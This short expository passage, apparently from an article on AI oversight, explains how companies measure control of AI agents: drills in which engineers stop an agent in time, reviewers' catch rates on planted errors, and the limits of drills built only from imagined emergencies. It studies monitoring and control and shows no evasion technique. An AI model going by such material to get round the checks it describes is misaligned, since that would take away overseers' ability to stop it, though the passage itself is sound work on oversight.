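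Companies can more easily measure the steps that come before a failure. If engineers stop an agent in time in 270 out of 300 varied drills, their true success rate in such drills is probably between 86% and 93%, and the company can study the 30 failures. It can also count how many planted errors reviewers catch and how many valid warnings they dismiss. Companies must still use judgement to estimate how much a better score reduces the chance of a disaster, because the drills include only emergencies that somebody thought of.
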